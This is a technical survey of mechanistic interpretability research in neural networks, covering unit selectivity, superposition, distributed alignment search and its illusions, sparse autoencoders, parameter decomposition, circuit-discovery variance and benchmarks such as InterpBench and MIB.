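Researchers often look for units that respond to a single category, on the assumption that these units matter most. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured each unit's selectivity in image classifiers:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when the unit was ablated.

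Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that removing one unit might hardly change average accuracy over 1,000 categories while making the network much worse at a few of them. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. Discouraging selectivity improved one network's test accuracy by over two percentage points. This shows that networks can do well without selective units, but a network that has them may still rely on them for particular categories.

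### More features than units

A network can also represent more features than it has units, by giving them directions that aren't at right angles. This is called superposition. It works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Here are three features in two units:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction, adding up the products, and setting a negative total to zero. When only feature 1 is active, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are each 0.5. Sparsity matters because it makes this interference rare.

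Removing the second unit leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because both readings are now 0.25 whichever of the two is active. Removing the first unit deletes feature 1 and lowers the readings for features 2 and 3 to 0.75. The first unit is also feature 1's direction, so even removing a feature's exact direction can weaken other features.

Whole computations can share units in this way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-built network that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 units, provided only one circuit is active at a time.

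### Searching for a direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about what the network computes. One test case shows a network two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs match or both differ. The hypothesis is that the network first decides whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two answers. To look for the left answer, a researcher does the following:

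1. Choose a layer and the number of directions that might hold the left answer.
2. Run the network on two inputs, A and B, and rotate both sets of activations onto new axes.
3. Replace B's values on the chosen axes with A's, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the output is what the hypothesis predicts for B with A's left answer.
5. Test the rotation on new pairs of inputs. The share of correct outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

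For a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

If the outputs match under all such swaps, the hypothesised algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers couldn't match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but found it after rotating the network's activations. The paper connects this result to the connectionists' finding that trained networks tend to learn distributed representations.

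*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that DAS, principal components analysis and sparse autoencoders can all produce the same kind of component, a number read by projecting the activations onto a line. Unlike the other two, DAS chooses the line by its effect on the output. It needs a hypothesis in advance, and *PLOT* (2026) points out that it may also need a separate search at every place in the network where the hypothesized variable might be.

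### Patching a route the network doesn't use

A direction that has the right effect may still not be one the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

Y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Here h₁ tracks the input but is disconnected from the output, h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose x = 1, and a researcher patches in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for x = 5. The patch produces this output without changing h₃, because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs makes h₂ nonzero.

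They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, trying to make the model prefer the repeated name. DAS looked for a direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. A fall of over 100% in the logit difference means that the average preference reversed:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Fall after removing the disconnected part of the direction |
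|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | – |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | – |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, yet patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which the MLP's output weights map to zero. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part hardly changed the effect of patching. That direction also fits the known circuit, in which attention heads send the position of the repeated name through the stream. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, which may explain why edits to facts can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little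 effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network supports part of the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the axes are rotated, the "illusory" direction carries the signal, so whether h₃ is the real route depends on the choice of axes. They reply that in GPT-2 the same rotation would mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. A disconnected part therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion, but the contrast with patching the whole MLP is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use this direction to pass on the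 position.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to reveal a variable. Some networks may store variables in more complicated ways, so researchers might want to allow more flexible maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different hidden activations, that every layer has activations that would produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that give that answer, so the map does the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

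Their experiments went further than the theorem because the networks didn't have to solve the task. On a version of the Mary-and-John task, a nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. A linear map came close to that accuracy only on a fully trained model.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this always explains anything. A good explanation should predict what happens on new kinds of input. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child really uses the three-step algorithm, the algorithm should also work for pairs of arrows, but a map tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that. This standard is sensible, but testing a map only on new examples of the same kind is too weak, because the maps on random networks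 passed that test.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although gender has no such effect in English. Suppose a model stores gender as g (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and chooses the verb using a second value, n, with a singular verb when n is below 0 and a plural one when it is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. A linear map can define a component as g + ½n and change its value by altering only n. The component is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Giving the "man" sentence a value of 0.5 requires n = 3, which makes the verb plural. A rotation can't raise n above 0 in this example, because it has to read and change a component along the same direction.

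They found such a component in Pythia-1B using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. That component was implausible, but the same kind of map also found a plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Swapping its value changed the answer by 10, as predicted. Yet removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated, but the geometry also suggested a false match. The direction along which the inputs differed was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions weren't at right angles for subject-verb agreement, where the match was genuine.

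### Sparse features and their circuits

A sparse autoencoder needs no hypothesis about what the network computes. It rebuilds a layer's activations x from a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

Training the autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on total feature activity. The autoencoder usually has many more features than there are units, so it can separate features in superposition. To test a feature's importance, a researcher subtracts the feature's activity times its direction from x, or uses gradients to estimate the effect of doing so.

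In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues used these features as the components of circuits. They used gradient methods to estimate each feature's indirect effect, kept the features with the largest effects, and ablated the rest. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features explained most of the model's performance on their grammar tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. They also studied a classifier that had learned to judge people's professions partly by gender. When they removed the features in its circuit that seemed to be about gender, the classifier relied much less on gender.

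Later comparisons were less favourable to sparse features. On the 2025 *MIB* benchmark, they were no better than neurons for locating a hypothesised variable. DAS did best, though it has the advantage of training on the variable in question. Circuits of sparse features were also no more task-specific than circuits of MLP units in the tests described earlier. Here too, selectivity did not imply importance. Dana Arad and colleagues (2025) found that features responding to a clear pattern of inputs rarely had a strong, coherent effect on the output.

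These features also depend partly on the autoencoder's size, which the researcher chooses. A larger autoencoder often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones, which changes the number of components. Attribution graphs use similar features and have the same problem.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

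W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the activity along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. A second network learns a *causal importance* g for every subcomponent on every input, from 0 (safe to remove) to 1 (needed in full). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* trains both by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn between 0 and 1

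The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. An earlier version of the method estimated importance from gradients.

In the example networks, a single subcomponent that reads h1 + h2 can include both output weights. With a mask of m, the output on the clean input is min(1, 2m) in the either-unit network and max(0, 2m − 1) in the both-units network. The output stays at 1 for any m of at least ½ in the either-unit network but only for m = 1 in the both-units network, so the lowest safe importances are ½ and 1. This measure therefore distinguishes the networks even though it treats h1 and h2 as one part.

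Random masks also rule out decompositions in which each piece reproduces the answer to one training example and only that piece counts as important for that example. Such a decomposition would give the right answers if every other piece were completely off, but randomly switching some of them on would make the answers wrong.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used small networks whose mechanisms were already known. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the method to text by scoring importance at each position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" probably matters more to what comes next than the first. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained against both random masks and masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use,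 of which an average of 205 had an importance above 0 at each position. Allowing up to eight times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use, whereas the number of features in comparable activation-based methods grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

Their results also cast doubt on treating attention heads as units. One head in layer 1 looked like a standard "previous token" head, but several others also attended to recent tokens. A single pair of subcomponents, spread across the heads in that layer, produced much of this behaviour. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had little effect. Ablating one head at a time would have removed only part of this mechanism each time.

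The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The importance scores also failed when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to ablate supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can combine many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable. For now, a low score means that a subcomponent is safe to remove in most combinations, but not all.

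### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can train a network whose units are easier to separate, instead of looking for better parts in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most weights to be zero throughout training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. To find the circuit for a task, they learned which units to keep and set the rest to their mean activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

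One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Individual neurons are good components here, and a researcher can follow the whole mechanism by reading a few weights, much as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their symmetry network.

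At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A clean circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that an ordinary model solves the task the same way. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with maps between their activations, but they describe those results as preliminary.

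## Rival explanations and tests against known answers

Two researchers can each find a circuit that passes its tests and still disagree about how a behaviour works. Both could be right, for example if they studied different trained networks.

In Mozer and Smolensky's task with toy trains, two rules separate the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. One rule is that eastbound trains have a long car and a triangular load. The other is that they have an open car or white wheels. Their trimming procedure always left the network with one of these two pairs of features, whereas the other procedures they tried succeeded in only 50–90% of runs.

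Both rules classify every train in the set correctly, but they aren't equivalent. A train with a long car and a triangular load, but no open car or white wheels, is eastbound by one rule and westbound by the other.

Shultz and Elman trained three networks on each of their tasks and found that the networks for a given task differed in their parts but drew the same distinctions. In one task, the networks had to say whether the sum of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In all three, one component of the contributions ran from "greater" through "equal" to "less", and another separated equal from unequal. Networks that learned both addition and multiplication also separated the two operations, although the number of hidden units varied. This agreement is weaker evidence of a shared method than it looks, because any network that gets the answers right has to make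 these distinctions somehow.

Explanations can differ between training runs without contradicting each other, because two networks can solve the same problem in different ways. It is more troubling if several incompatible explanations fit the same trained network.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check huge numbers of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or. They ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, 536 readings fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of about 45,500.

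They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for units that could be carrying out the steps. They found 159 matches between algorithm and network that correctly predicted the result of every swap of activations, including some for each algorithm.

A simpler network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Units n and p both compute A + B, and unit m computes max(0, A + B − 1). The output is ½n + ½p − 2m, which is 1 only when exactly one input is on. Units n and p can each be 0, 1 or 2. Either unit is an "or" gate if only 0 counts as "off", and an "and" gate if 0 and 1 both do. The gates determine the output as long as at least one of n and p is an "or", so three of the four combined readings fit.

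The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits.

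Some of these circuits would fail the completeness test, just as a circuit of h1 alone fails it in the either-unit network. But the test can't show whether n is an "or" gate or an "and" gate.

### Circuits that change with the data and settings

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether repeated searches find the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran this check on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

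Some of the variation comes from the model itself. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across inputs was about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, possibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the original examples, many of them repeated.

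Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the year-completion task, six of the seven settings tried on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of examples. Yet one of these circuits, with 10 connections, shared only three with the most typical circuit, which had 28. On the Mary-and-John task, a circuit of nine connections shared only one with the typical circuit, which had six. This result is less informative because all the circuits for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of sentences, so they were poor explanations.

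Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their circuits vary, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They note that unstable results don't prove that a model has several equally good circuits, because some of the variation comes from small samples and approximate scores.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) suggests that better methods can remove some of this variance. In tests on resampled data, the paper's scoring method, CEAP, found circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG (EAP with averaged gradients) and about as faithful. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a search that pools templates may be mixing several mechanisms.

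### Does there have to be one explanation?

One reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Rival explanations of a network often make different predictions. The explanation "h1 produces the output" predicts that removing h1 from the either-unit network will turn the output off, but the output stays on. When two explanations predict different results for an intervention, a researcher can run it to find out which is wrong.

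Another reply is to judge an explanation by its use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues took this view in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues, arguing that a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) can be useful for predicting and controlling a model even if the model normally uses another route. On this view, the right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to turn on the either-unit network's output only needs to know about h1, but turning it off requires knowing about h2 as well.

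Researchers can also add criteria. The obvious one, preferring the smallest circuit, still left more than one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. In the either-unit network, it would produce a tie between h1 and h2, and both answers would be incomplete. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including why some parts can be left out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

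### Building networks with known answers

The best way to find out whether a method gives wrong answers is to try it on a network whose mechanism is already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. A RASP operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head.

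One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP layer marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½. Another program sorts numbers by counting how many are no larger than each one, then moving each number to the position that matches its count.

Compiled networks are unusually tidy. Most of their weights are zero, they have no normalisation, and each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. In most of them, the components also barely interact.

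Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic test cases by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified Mary-and-John circuit. They assigned each step of the program to a component, then trained the network to do three things:

- give the right answers
- respond as the program would when they swap an assigned component's activation with its value from another input
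- keep the same answer when they swap the activation of any unassigned component

The third requirement was needed to stop unassigned components from affecting the output. With it, the networks followed the intended circuits, and their weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights do.

Gupta and colleagues tried five search methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests one connection at a time, and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because training had made the gradients very small.

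Gupta and colleagues regard their collection as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large model. But the poor result for plain EAP may reflect how they trained the networks. Success is also hard to generalise to real models, which contain backup components that are among the hardest to find. The second requirement rules out backups, because a backup would keep the output on after a swap that should turn it off.

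Known circuits can also serve as training data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight cases to InterpBench and trains a neural network on labelled circuits to predict circuits in models it hasn't seen. The results are preliminary and don't show that this method works better than searching each model separately.

### Scoring methods on ordinary models

The 2025 benchmark *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares methods mainly on models whose circuits nobody knows. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions. A method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The faithfulness of each circuit C is

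f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

CPR = average of f over all circuit sizes

CMD = average of |1 − f| over all circuit sizes

A high CPR means the circuits contain components that help with the task, and a low CMD means they behave like the full model. If f is 0.6 over half the range of sizes and 1.4 over the other half, the CPR is 1, which looks perfect, but the CMD is 0.4.

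The benchmark also includes one built network with a known Mary-and-John circuit. There, the score is how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5. The other columns give the CMD, where lower is better:

| Method | Built network | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
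| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the tasks and both scores. Exact patching did worse than guessing on the built network but had the best CMD on GPT-2 small. This may be partly because the researchers ran it on fewer examples to save time, and partly because it tests each connection alone. By contrast, EAP using average values as replacements scored 0.78 on the built network but had a poor CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 small. One built network isn't much evidence, but these results give little reason to expect the best method on built networks to be the best on trained ones.

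A good CMD shows only that a circuit preserves the behaviour, not that the circuit is correct, because dozens of circuits in a small network can preserve the behaviour perfectly.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable. DAS found the position of the correct choice in multiple-choice questions fairly reliably. But when the task was to find the "carry the one" variable in addition, DAS and the other methods did no better than chance on Gemma-2 and only slightly better on Llama-3.1. The models may not use such a variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't detect.

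### Newer results

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition using this benchmark. One team averaged the scores from several methods and usually got the best CPR on the tasks it entered. On the Mary-and-John task with GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, so on average its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between resamples of the data and got especially good CMD scores. Its one bad result was a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG scored 0.14.

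A third team added nonlinear functions to DAS, which raised average accuracy on Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% when the team looked for the country a city is in. For the carry step, the version the team tested did no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods like these may find variables that the model doesn't have, a problem Sutter and colleagues had shown with random networks.

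*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested relevance patching (RelP) on Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method of removing heads in groups with the rival method MAttr on 12 model-task combinations. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. The average CMD was about 0.24 for the group-removal method and 0.92 for MAttr, so the group-removal method is better suited to explaining the model's actual behaviour.

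### Can a large model have a short explanation?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that tracing its smallest parts is the wrong way to understand it. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the article argues, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. As evidence, the article cites a study in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components worked less well after a slight change in the format of the questions.

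This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker argument against one of a single behaviour. The explanation "find the names and drop the repeated one" is short because the reader already knows what a name is. GPT-2 small needs many weights to recognise names, but explaining how it chooses between two names doesn't require explaining how it recognises them.

The benchmark roughly shows how small circuits can be. If a method's circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the connections and everything above it, its CMD would be about 0.01. EAP-IG's CMD is that low or lower on names and arithmetic in Llama-3.1, so a small fraction of the connections is nearly enough for those tasks. On the hard science questions, the best CMD in the original benchmark was 0.18. Either better methods will find smaller circuits for such questions or, as the critics would expect,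 no smaller circuits exist.

Mozer and Smolensky responded early to the worry about unusual cases. They suggested that someone trying to understand a network might prefer a simple version that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right. In their network with a rule and one exception, trimming the exception unit would leave a simple rule that covers 15 of the 16 cases. That is enough for a reader who wants the general idea, but not for one who is worried about the remaining case. Their relevance measure had also identified the unit that handles the exception, so one more clause would complete the explanation. A large model may have too many exceptions to list, in which case readers can safely rely on an explanation only if it specifies which inputs it covers.

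The article recommends instead studying patterns of activity across many neurons and changing them to control a model. Rival explanations are still possible, because changing such a pattern (a direction in activation space) can alter the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.
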